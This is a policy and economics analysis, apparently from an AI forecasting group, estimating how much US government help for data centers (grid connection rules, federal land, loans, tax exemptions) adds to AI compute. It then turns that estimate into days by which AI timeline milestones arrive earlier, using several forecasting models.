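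| January–March 2025 | Technology investment growing at 36% | White House launch of Stargate | Early 2027 |
| April–June 2025 | Technology investment growing at 20% | List of 16 Energy Department sites | Spring 2027 |
| July–September 2025 | Technology investment growing at 5% | Order to speed federal permits for data centers | Summer 2027 |
| October–December 2025 | Largest firms' spending for the year passes $400 billion | Request for new grid rules, AEP and Crane loans | Late 2027 |
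| 2026 | Four firms expect to spend $720–740 billion | Southern Company loan, Portsmouth project, grid orders | 2028 |

The investment figures come from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026). They cover information processing equipment and software and are annualized, so 36 percent means a rise of about 8 percent within the quarter. Purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annualized rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the same three quarters.

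Investment grew fastest in the quarter when federal help had barely begun, and companies had presumably ordered most of that quarter's machines in 2024. Growth fell as the federal acts accumulated, but this does not show that they slowed investment. Companies may have caused the early peak by rushing to import servers before new tariffs, in which case the tariffs would have affected only the timing of those purchases.

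Spending by the largest companies kept climbing. The International Energy Agency's April 2026 report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projected that it would rise by 75 percent in 2026, to about $700 billion. By October, four companies alone planned to spend more than that. But spending is a poor measure of capacity during a shortage, because when memory makers raise prices, companies spend more for the same number of chips.

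Researchers can use a past trend to estimate what companies would have built without a policy only if they agree on how to extend that trend. The largest yearly addition before 2025 was 6.2 gigawatts. If additions had stayed at that level, companies would have built 12.4 gigawatts over 2025 and 2026. At 28 percent annual growth they would have built 18.1 gigawatts, and at MISO's 43 percent they would have built 21.5. The highest baseline is 9.1 gigawatts above the lowest, and there are reasonable arguments for each. A policy that raised construction by 5 percent would have added about 1 gigawatt, too little to detect with that much uncertainty.

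Watten and colleagues had a similar problem with electricity prices, because data center companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. It helps predict where data centers were built, and the economists argue that it has no other connection to electricity prices after accounting for population and GDP. A study of federal help would need a similar factor, one that affects which places get help but has no other connection to data center construction. The location of old nuclear weapons sites looks promising, since it determines which counties have Energy Department land to offer. But some of those sites also have unusually strong power lines, which would attract data centers even without a new federal program.

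Comparing the United States with other countries is no easier. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the country has roughly half of the world's data center capacity. If federal help drew projects from abroad, that share should rise, but it would also rise if American companies preferred to build at home. Governments in Britain, France and the Gulf were also adding help, so none of those places can serve as an example of building without government support.

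Timing may solve part of this problem, because only unusually fast sites that owe their approval to an act of 2025 can be running by late 2026. Measures that let finished buildings run sooner can take effect faster, for example relaxing the rules on backup generators or delaying the retirement of a nearby coal plant. Those measures are the first place to look for an effect in current capacity.

Announced plans are a worse baseline than past construction. In mid-2026, T&D World's *FERC Orders “Aggressive Targeted Action” to Speed Power to Support Data Centers* reported JP Morgan's finding that builders had not started on about 60 percent of the capacity they planned for 2027. Projects with their own power plants take 13 months on average, so some might still open on time, but a site that started in June 2026 and waited for grid power would typically open in mid-2028. Much of the 2027 capacity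 will therefore be late even if federal help works well. Comparing the outcome with the announcements would make that help look like a failure, though it would look like a success if every site that eventually opened were counted.

### What forecasters expected before 2025

Forecasts from before 2025 offer a second baseline because forecasters didn't know which federal acts were coming, but the forecasts differ too much to be very useful.

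EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) projected that data centers would use between 4.6 and 9.1 percent of American electricity in 2030. EPRI's 2026 projection, which Watten and colleagues cite, is 9 to 17 percent, up from about 4.5 percent in 2024. The midpoint of the projected range rose by about 6 percentage points, to 13 percent.

Government help could explain only a small part of that revision. If all such help raised capacity in 2030 by 5 percent, the midpoint without it would be 12.4 percent, so help would account for 0.6 points, or a tenth of the change. If help raised capacity by 10 percent, it would account for a fifth. The rest would have to come from stronger demand for AI or from changes in how EPRI makes its projections. EPRI's earlier and new figures are both forecasts, and the shortages could keep actual use in 2030 well below the new range.

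A second forecast from 2024, in the IEA's *Electricity 2024*, looks too high. It projected that the world's data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, would use between 620 and 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. The agency's April 2026 report puts use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, excluding cryptocurrency. If use grows by 17 percent again, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 terawatt-hours in 2026. Even with a generous allowance for mining, that is probably below the middle of the projected range. A researcher who used the EPRI forecast as the counterfactual might conclude that governments had doubled American demand, while one who used the IEA forecast might conclude that they had reduced world demand.

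The IEA's forecast of April 2025 was much more accurate. Growth in 2025 matched it, and the agency's central projection for 2030 has hardly changed since. If we used that forecast as the counterfactual, we would estimate that later federal acts had almost no effect. But the agency published it after the Stargate launch, and forecasters often include the effects of policies they expect. When a government then adopts those policies, their effects don't appear as a gap between forecast and outcome, however large they are.

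Companies are investing more than the IEA expected, but its projection to 2030 has stayed close to the earlier one. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to limits in the supply of energy and technology. That fits the minimum model, in which extra money adds nothing once another input has run out. To estimate what government help can add, we therefore need to know which input is scarcest.

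### Eight inputs, ranked

In November 2026 the IEA slightly raised its projection of data centers' electricity use in 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Averaged over the year, that is 59 gigawatts more than in 2025. Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* that, according to the same outlook, growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. The agency does not say which of these limits growth most.

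Builders and their suppliers also disagree about which shortage limits AI compute. TSMC has blamed chips, while Microsoft has blamed power and late suppliers, and each could be right about its own business.

The table ranks eight inputs by how likely each is to limit the world's total AI compute through the end of 2027. The order is a judgment based mainly on how easily builders can work around each shortage.

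| Input | Sign of shortage | Way around it | What Washington could change by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | AI chips take nearly all high-bandwidth memory | Convert ordinary memory lines | Very little |
| Chip packaging | On the IEA's list of bottlenecks | Build more packaging lines | Very little |
| Grid connection | 25 months for an average US grid project | On-site gas, older buildings, flexible demand | Rules for connecting |
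| Logic chips | TSMC's factories can't meet demand | Outbid makers of phones and PCs | Tariffs, some factory support |
| Gas turbines | Orders rose 70% in 2025 | Smaller engines, batteries | Who gets them first |
| Transformers | Abilene opened with temporary ones | Temporary or older units | Who gets them first |
| Local consent | Bans, moratoriums, canceled projects | Another county | Federal land |
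| Finance | Spending exceeds what firms can fund alone | Bonds, partners, supplier guarantees | Loans and guarantees |

Memory is the first limit because AI companies have almost no other buyers left to outbid for it. According to the IEA's April report, the shortage of high-bandwidth memory developed over about six months and is expected to last until at least the end of 2027. New memory factories take years to build, most of them are in Asia, and American permits would not get them built sooner.

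One expensive option for a company without a grid connection is to generate its own power from gas. The IEA estimates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center's demand, so a gigawatt of turbines supports only about 0.6 to 0.8 gigawatts of data center. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American projects. Because turbines are scarce, the agency also doubts that on-site power is a faster route for the industry as a whole.

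The best argument for ranking power first among the shortages is that companies are willing to pay for the extra equipment. If chips were the only limit, data halls with power would be standing empty, and nobody would build spare gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Some companies clearly have, or expect to have, more chips than the grid will power. But even when the world's supply of chips is fixed, a company with a large order will pay a lot for power because otherwise a rival would get the chips.

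Chip supply seems somewhat more likely than power to limit the world total through 2027, with perhaps a 60 percent chance. On that estimate, an extra gigawatt of connected sites in 2027 would add an expected 0.4 gigawatts or so of running compute. Power should become more likely to be the limit later, as memory makers finish new factories and the easiest grid connections run out. Measures that improve the grid slowly may therefore take effect when they are most useful.

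The sites already planned in some places would need more power than the grid can carry. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the November outlook, reports that fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more power than today's total peak demand. Developers will not build them all, but the ones they do build will compete for the same lines and substations.

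Finance is last because the largest companies still find money more easily than chips or power. It could move up the ranking quickly, and a sharp fall in lending would reverse the order of the table. The IEA points out that data center investment has outgrown what companies can pay for from their own balance sheets, so construction now depends on investors' and lenders' willingness to fund it.

### Federal rules for connecting to the grid

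The federal government can do more about grid connection than about any other scarce input. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. States regulate retail sales and decide which power plants to allow and where. A data center buys power at retail but needs the transmission grid, so FERC and the states both have some authority over its connection.

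In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large electricity users and asked for final action by the end of April 2026. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026) reports more than 3,500 pages of public comments. FERC missed the deadline. In mid-April it announced that it would act by June instead, according to the *FERC Docket Tracker* (2026) from ACEG, a transmission advocacy group.

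On June 18 it issued six separate orders in place of a national rule. Each of the six regional grid operators under its authority had to explain why its existing rules for large users were fair or propose better ones. FERC named five areas for reform:

- faster ways to apply for transmission service and study its effects
- protection for other customers against the costs of serving large users
- rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant
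- new kinds of service for users that can reduce their demand
- joint studies of power plants and the data centers near them

FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, argued that six orders would bring lasting reform sooner than a national rule (McGuireWoods, *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders*). Analysts told Bloomberg Law that the orders also protect FERC for now from lawsuits over how far its authority reaches (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*, 2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that the orders were less than the Trump administration wanted but put the grid operators on a "short leash".

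The operators then asked for more time. PJM, whose territory includes Virginia's data center cluster and most of Ohio, got a 90-day pause, and FERC (2026) moved its response deadline to November 16. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, reports that five operators have now submitted major reforms. FERC has not yet decided on PJM's plan, so no data center can have opened early because of it. PJM (2026) asked for a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027.

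PJM proposes to study new power plants and large users together and to finish in one year instead of two. The compute this would add depends on what each data center is waiting for. If the study were the last obstacle for 3 gigawatts of data centers, finishing a year sooner would add 3 gigawatt-years, but it would add nothing if their power plants needed another two years anyway. PJM acknowledges that generation and transmission are both falling behind demand, and that its planners can influence only the speed of the studies. The advocacy group Power for Tomorrow notes that PJM's last capacity auction, where it pays suppliers in advance to have power available, fell 6.6 gigawatts short.

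PJM's offer of limited service could matter more. It would let a data center connect before the grid upgrades are complete if it accepts limits on its use of the lines. As an invented example, suppose a 1-gigawatt site would otherwise wait two years for new lines, but can connect at once if it switches off for 2 percent of each year, or about 175 hours. It would gain 1.96 gigawatt-years before the lines are ready, which is why the right to connect early can be worth far more than a cheap loan. Utility Dive's collection *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that FERC has approved a similar service for SPP, the grid operator for the central plains.

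FERC has been less willing to let operators impose such limits. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. The commission thought the plan intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Later filings may meet the same objections. Other operators' November proposals include rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

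The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large buyers of electricity, supported the request for a pause in August. But its director of transmission policy now argues that PJM's new plan would delay both new power plants and new customers (Miller 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). If one delayed power plant can hold up the data centers studied alongside it, combining the reviews of power plants and data centers could lengthen some waits, even if the average wait falls.

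Nobody knows how many real projects are waiting, so any estimate of how much compute faster connection studies would add is uncertain. The grid operator PJM has no connection queue for large users and relies on utilities to report them (PJM, 2026). In September, 12 utilities presented their proposed additions, and PJM began checking how likely the projects were to go ahead. Some may be duplicate requests, and studying those faster would add no compute.

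FERC's orders also leave out some of the busiest places, including the main Texas grid, which is largely outside the commission's authority, and Georgia, where a single utility runs most of the grid and there is no regional operator. FERC has encouraged utilities in regions like Georgia's to propose similar changes and has left open the option of a national rule. FERC also did not prompt everything in the operators' new rules. SPP had created a fast track for large users before June 2026, and several other operators were already working on theirs, because their customers were pressing for faster connections.

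### When local governments refuse

Local opposition has become a more serious obstacle since 2024. About 70 percent of Americans say they oppose having a data center near them, according to a survey that Watten and colleagues cite. Many cities and towns have adopted moratoriums, and some state legislators have proposed statewide bans. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that on November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states.

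One of the main complaints is that data centers raise electricity bills, and in March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers. The evidence up to 2024 does not support the complaint. Watten and colleagues estimate that data center growth lowered the average household's electricity rate by about 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. But they warn that shortages could reverse the effect, and an average from earlier years may not persuade voters whose bills have risen.

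The same government help adds more compute when local opposition limits what companies could build without it. In 2024, a company that did not get federal land could usually build on private land nearby, so an offer of federal land added little. If the county now bans data centers, the same offer might decide whether the project goes ahead.

To illustrate the size of the change with invented numbers, suppose a protected public site holds 1 gigawatt. A private site nearby would have faced a 5 percent chance of a local veto in 2024 and would face a 30 percent chance now. After a veto, the builder would have an 80 percent chance of opening elsewhere a year late and a 20 percent chance of giving up.

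| Chance of a veto | Expected capacity saved for good | Expected gain from avoiding delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.01 GW | 0.04 GW-years |
| 30 percent | 0.06 GW | 0.24 GW-years |

Public land is six times more valuable in the second case, but the permanent gain is still only 6 percent of the site's capacity. The gain in compute is even smaller if the builder can run its chips somewhere else in the meantime, which is probably possible while memory is scarce.

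Federal land also gives only limited protection from local opposition. A campus on an old weapons site may need a new power line across private farms, where residents can still object, and SB Energy plans to start its Portsmouth project on private parcels. State governments could override local bans on a much larger area of land. But state politicians answer to many of the same voters, and Texas, long one of the easiest places to build, reportedly has a moratorium. In a state like that, government help may only cancel out another government's restriction. Whether the resulting compute counts as additional depends on whether the baseline includes that restriction.

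The industry's critics and some of its defenders reply that blocked projects move to another county. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and 41 ballot measures can't have closed more than a small fraction of them. Companies already look at several sites at once, and Microsoft's interest in the land OpenAI gave up at Abilene shows how easily demand moves between sites.

This reply is convincing for a handful of bans but less so for hundreds. Counties with strong power lines, fiber and water attract the most proposals, so they are likely to see the most opposition. If those counties impose bans first, the remaining counties will on average have worse sites, and builders will need more new transmission lines to use them. A developer that has to move to another utility's territory may also have to restart its grid study, which currently takes up to two years in PJM.

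Opposition and shortages stop projects, but cancellations don't show how much capacity the country loses, because developers may build elsewhere. JP Morgan's analysts found that developers canceled at least 20 projects, worth nearly $42 billion, in the first quarter of 2026 because of permitting and infrastructure problems. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total about 1.1 gigawatts if they were all AI capacity. To measure the loss, researchers could follow each developer and tenant for two or three years and check whether the same number of megawatts appeared in another county, and how much later. They would also need to separate the projects that residents stopped from those that lacked power, because public land would do little to solve a power shortage but would help projects that residents oppose.

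## What the estimates do to forecasts of AI timelines

American government help probably brings very capable AI forward by between a day and two months, with a middle estimate of about two weeks. The effect could be years if the help prevented a collapse in the growth of compute. These figures come from adding up the compute that each kind of help might add, then estimating how long the world would otherwise have taken to build it.

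### A range for the additional compute

No published estimate combines the different kinds of help, so the range below is an original calculation. It estimates how much less AI capacity would exist at the end of 2028 and 2030 without five kinds of American help to sites that open from 2026 onward. Here the but-for share counts only capacity that companies would not have opened at any site by the date in question, and displacement counts capacity lost anywhere in the world.

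- State tax exemptions. Most new American AI capacity opens in states that have one. If every state repealed its exemption and builders had fixed budgets, they would build about 5 percent less, which is the middle but-for share.
- Federal land. Portsmouth should have 0.8 gigawatts in 2028 and, if the rest opens steadily until 2032, about 5 gigawatts by the end of 2030. A private site nearby is on a similar schedule, so the middle share is only 20 percent.
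- Federal loans. The power plants they finance total about 8.4 gigawatts, and the borrowers had mostly committed to them already. The calculation generously assumes that all of this power goes to AI.
- Faster grid connections and permits. Nobody knows how many sites these will help, so 5 and 20 gigawatts are guesses. If 20 gigawatts open steadily over two years, each site four months early, then about a sixth of them would still be closed at the end of the period without the help.
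- The Stargate launch. Epoch AI projects more than 9 gigawatts at the American sites by 2029. The chronology of Abilene suggests a middle share of about 5 percent.

The middle displacement rate for land, loans and connections is 0.6, because chips have roughly a 60 percent chance of limiting the world total. The rate is higher for tax exemptions and the launch, which supply neither chips nor power. Table cells with three numbers give the low, middle and high cases, and all capacities are in gigawatts.

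| Help | Assisted by 2028 and 2030 | But-for share | Displacement | Added by 2028 | Added by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tax exemptions | 20 and 43 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.10 | 0.95 / 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.02 / 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.04 / 0.43 / 1.72 |
| Federal land | 0.8 and 5 | 0.05 / 0.20 / 0.50 | 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.00 / 0.06 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.40 / 1.75 |
| Federal loans | 2 and 8 | 0.01 / 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.00 / 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.16 / 1.12 |
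| Faster connections and permits | 5 and 20 | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.40 | 0.9 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.03 / 0.30 / 1.40 | 0.10 / 1.20 / 5.60 |
| Stargate launch | 7 and 9 | 0 / 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.95 / 0.8 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.07 / 0.56 | 0 / 0.09 / 0.72 |
| Total | | | | 0.05 / 0.67 / 3.32 | 0.18 / 2.28 / 10.91 |

Government purchases of AI services are too small to change these totals. Some sites receive several kinds of help, so the high case probably counts part of their capacity twice. It also requires every input to be high at once, which is unlikely.

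To turn gigawatts into a percentage, we need a forecast of AI capacity, and the available forecasts count different things. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that all American data centers will need 148 gigawatts of grid connections in 2030, but assumes they will use only half of that on average. S&P Global (2026) expects American data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, to need about 183 gigawatts of grid power. *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (Energy Connects, 2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts 110 gigawatts. The latest scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) range from 56 to 132 gigawatts of IT capacity, up from 35 to 44 in 2024.

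The middle of EPRI's range is about 54 gigawatts above the 2024 level, or roughly 70 once we add cooling and other overheads. The calculation uses 70 gigawatts as American AI capacity in 2030. This counts some growth that will not be AI and leaves out AI capacity that already existed in 2024, but the two errors partly cancel. An older estimate by EPRI and Epoch AI, which the American Public Power Association reported, put the 2030 capacity at more than 50 gigawatts.

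Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they ran at once. The chips themselves would use 12 gigawatts, and servers, networks, cooling and other equipment would use the rest. If the United States has 70 percent of the world's AI capacity in 2030, slightly less than its recent share, the world total will be 100 gigawatts. With steady growth from 2025, capacity in 2028 would be about 45 gigawatts in the United States and about 60 worldwide.

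The next table gives f, the percentage by which help raises capacity above what would exist without it.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2028 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| World, 2028 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6 |
| United States, 2030 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 18 |
| World, 2030 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 12 |

The American figures are a little low if some of the extra chips would otherwise have gone abroad. The world figures leave out help from other governments.

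The but-for shares account for most of the spread. If we keep displacement at its middle values and vary every but-for share from low to high, the 2030 total goes from 0.7 to 6.1 gigawatts. If we vary only displacement, the total ranges between 0.6 and 4.1 gigawatts. The most important single input is the but-for share for faster connections and permits, which depends on how many months the help saves. Varying it alone moves the total from 1.5 to 4.3 gigawatts, and it has the least evidence behind it of any input.

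### From gigawatts to days

Suppose compute grows by a factor of g every year, so that without help it would be K × gᵗ after t years. Help that raises it permanently by a fraction f gives (1 + f) × K × gᵗ. The world with help is then ahead by s years, where

gˢ = 1 + f, so s = ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g)

The faster compute grows, the less time a given percentage is worth, because the world without help catches up sooner.

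Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025 and OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

Power forecasts imply that compute will grow much more slowly than it has so far. An increase from 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 100 in 2030 is 27 percent a year. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its compute quadrupled, so each watt did about a third more computation every year. If that improvement continues, 27 percent more power a year would multiply compute by about 1.7 annually. Either compute growth will slow sharply or the power forecasts are too low.

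The table shows the days gained at several growth rates. The 2.3 and 12 percent columns show the middle and high cases for the world in 2030.

| Annual growth in compute | f = 2.3% | f = 5% | f = 12% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (largest training runs) | 5 | 11 | 26 | 41 |
| 4-fold (OpenAI) | 6 | 13 | 30 | 48 |
| 3-fold (world stock in 2025) | 8 | 16 | 38 | 61 |
| 1.7-fold (implied by power forecasts) | 16 | 34 | 78 | 125 |
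| 1.5-fold | 20 | 44 | 102 | 164 |

A 5 percent increase in compute therefore equals about 16 days of growth at today's rate, or six weeks if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year. A 20 percent increase equals about two months of growth at today's rate, or over five months at the slower one.

Better software shortens these gains. Forecasters often use "effective compute", which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of the software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that software efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. If that happened regardless of how much compute companies had, the formula would become

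s = ln(1 + f) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(3.5))

If compute triples every year, it grows 5 percent in about 16 days, so a 5 percent increase would bring AI timelines forward by about 16 days. If software would have closed half of that gap anyway, the increase would bring them forward by about 8 days.

But researchers need compute to find better software, since they test ideas by training models. Whitfill and colleagues represent this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

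dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software improves. In this model, the growth rate of software efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.

A lasting increase in compute therefore also raises software efficiency, eventually by a factor of (1 + f)^(λ/β). Together, they multiply effective compute by (1 + f)^(1 + λ/β). But the logarithm of effective compute was already growing 1 + λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of compute, so the factors of 1 + λ/β cancel and the time gained is again ln(1 + f) ÷ ln(g). A 5 percent increase in compute gains the full 16 days if software progress depends entirely on experiments, and between 8 and 16 days if it also depends on human researchers.

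### Getting ahead once or growing faster

All of this treats help as a one-off rise in the level of compute. Help that raised the growth rate would be worth more every year. If growth goes from g₀ to g₁, the lead after T years is

T × (ln(g₁) ÷ ln(g₀) − 1)

An increase from 3-fold to 3.1-fold would put the world ahead by 54 days after five years and 109 days after ten.

Most government help increases the stock of compute without permanently changing how fast it grows. A tax exemption that makes every year's construction 5 percent larger eventually makes the total stock 5 percent larger, but the stock then grows at the same rate as before. Opening a group of sites early increases the stock only for a while. In the middle case, f rises from 1.1 percent in 2028 to 2.3 percent in 2030 because more assisted sites are open by then, not because help keeps making growth faster.

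Government help could plausibly change the growth rate in one way, by shortening the time between generations of data centers. A company may wait to see what it can do with one generation before paying for a much larger one. Epoch AI expects lead times to lengthen as clusters grow, with a very large data center taking one to three years to build. If a company quadruples its compute every three years, its compute grows 1.59-fold a year. If help cuts each round to two and a half years, annual growth rises to 1.74-fold, and after five years the company is a year further ahead than it would have been without help.

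This is true only if government help saves the leading company six months in every round, the company finishes each site before starting the next, and it has enough chips to fill each site as it opens. In practice, companies overlap their projects and order sites years in advance. Still, saving a few months repeatedly could matter far more than a larger saving on a single campus.

### How timeline models use compute

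The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has one of the most detailed timeline models. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes compute both for training and for the experiments that improve software. In most of its simulations, software accounts for most of the progress. When the group lowered its projections for both the leading company's compute and its staff, its median date for an AI that can replace the best human programmers became about a year later. Including experiment compute in the model delayed the date by about another year.

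The group has since shortened its forecasts. Its main early milestone is Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. For its second-quarter update, the group estimated the date in three ways, using how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue and the length of the coding tasks AI can do. All three gave similar dates.

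If the milestone comes in mid-2028, government help has little time to matter. The middle case adds 1.1 percent to the world's compute by the end of that year, which equals three or four days of growth at current rates. The model's inputs are uncertain by more than that. The group has not updated its compute projections since December 2025, and one of its forecasters now expects more capital spending than the group assumed in them.

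The updated model also simulates the leading company's training run, so the company has to use compute before a software improvement makes its AI more capable. This makes the fastest scenarios less likely and lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute. A model that applied each software improvement to all past training would understate the effect of a large cut in compute, though the difference matters less for a 2 percent change.

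Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), covers a longer period. In the model, investment in chips, data centers and research produces effective compute. AI then automates more work, the economy grows, and some of the extra output is reinvested. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. A user could represent faster permits by lowering these costs, or a subsidy by making investment cheaper.

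The simple formula leaves out this loop, which could turn a small early increase in compute into a slightly higher growth rate. But *GATE* assumes a single planner who invests to maximize the whole population's consumption over time. Real companies also care about beating rivals and can't capture all the benefits of their research, so they may respond differently to government help. With its median settings, the model predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project. That is late enough for most of the sites now receiving help to have opened.

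Whitfill and colleagues study how compute affects "time horizon", a measure from METR, a research group that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. At a 50 percent success rate, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute grew at nearly the same rate, and the paper derives a simple rule from this:

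future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

All four growth rates are logarithmic. If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. To test part of the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope between compute and time horizon explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after they adjusted for inefficient training. They don't consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the relationship may flatten at the high end.

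Since compute and time horizon have grown at similar rates, a lasting 2.3 percent increase in compute should eventually lengthen the time horizon by about 2.3 percent. An AI that could have completed a 100-hour task could complete a task of about 102 hours instead. A slowdown in compute growth would have a much larger effect. If spending follows OpenAI's projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI in the model reaches 50 percent reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

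The rule assumes that compute, rather than research labor, limits software progress. If AI systems do most of the research, progress could be faster than the rule predicts after compute growth slows. A model from METR includes both labor and compute, so it is a useful check on the rule.

### Running the range through METR's model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has only eight parameters. Its central equation is

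dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − a))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and a is the share of AI research that AI has automated. As this share rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each gets more labor. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, increases. In the model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, at first about twofold a year. The model's median date for 99 percent automation is late 2032.

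We ran our range of estimates through this model with each parameter set to the middle of METR's range. Those settings give 99 percent automation in December 2032. The results below are our own calculations, in which we treat government help as a lasting increase in compute from January 2030.

| Case | Increase in world compute | Automation arrives earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 1 day |
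| Middle | 2.3% | 11 days |
| High | 12% | 54 days |

These gains are close to those from the simple formula, even though the model is more complicated. Extra compute lengthens the lead by speeding up software research for several years before the milestone, while software progress that doesn't depend on compute shortens it.

Uncertainty in METR's parameters affects the forecast date far more than government help does. METR found that the date depends most on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and on how much extra capability it takes to automate more research. Plausible values of either can move the date by a year or more. A forecaster with limited time would learn more by measuring one of these than by refining the estimate of the effect of Louisiana's tax exemption.

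### Who gets the extra chips

A gigawatt of AI compute could affect timelines a lot or hardly at all, depending on who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

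If the extra capacity goes to users in proportion to the compute they already have, every developer gains 2.3 percent in the middle case. If it all goes to one developer with 12 percent of the world's compute, that developer would have 14.3 gigawatts in 2030 instead of 12, an increase of 19 percent. With compute growing 1.7-fold a year, a 19 percent gain would put the developer about four months ahead of where it would otherwise be, compared with 16 days for a 2.3 percent gain.

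OpenAI's lease of 8 gigawatts at Portsmouth shows that one developer can take most of a government-assisted site. But OpenAI may have gained less than 8 gigawatts from the help. Without it, OpenAI could probably have outbid smaller customers for space elsewhere. Those customers would then have had less capacity, and OpenAI would have trained much the same models.

Leading developers may not be able to grow their compute faster than the world total for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20 percent share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world total, so government help that adds to the total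 will more directly affect what they can train.

How compute is used matters as well as who owns it. Whitfill and colleagues count compute used for training and experiments, but not compute used to serve customers. By that measure, a new site that only answers users' questions adds nothing directly to AI progress. But a company can move its customers to the new site and train models on the chips that used to serve them. Serving customers also brings in money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helped it pay for more compute.

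Size can limit this kind of switching, because a small data center built for local customers may not have room for a large training run. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies that large can move work between sites more easily than a builder with one campus.

### If help prevents a stall

Government help would matter most if it prevented a sharp slowdown in compute growth. In METR's model, with the same middle parameters, 99 percent automation would arrive around mid-2037 instead of December 2032 if compute grew by only 25 percent a year from 2029 onward. Help that prevented this slowdown would bring the milestone forward by about four and a half years.

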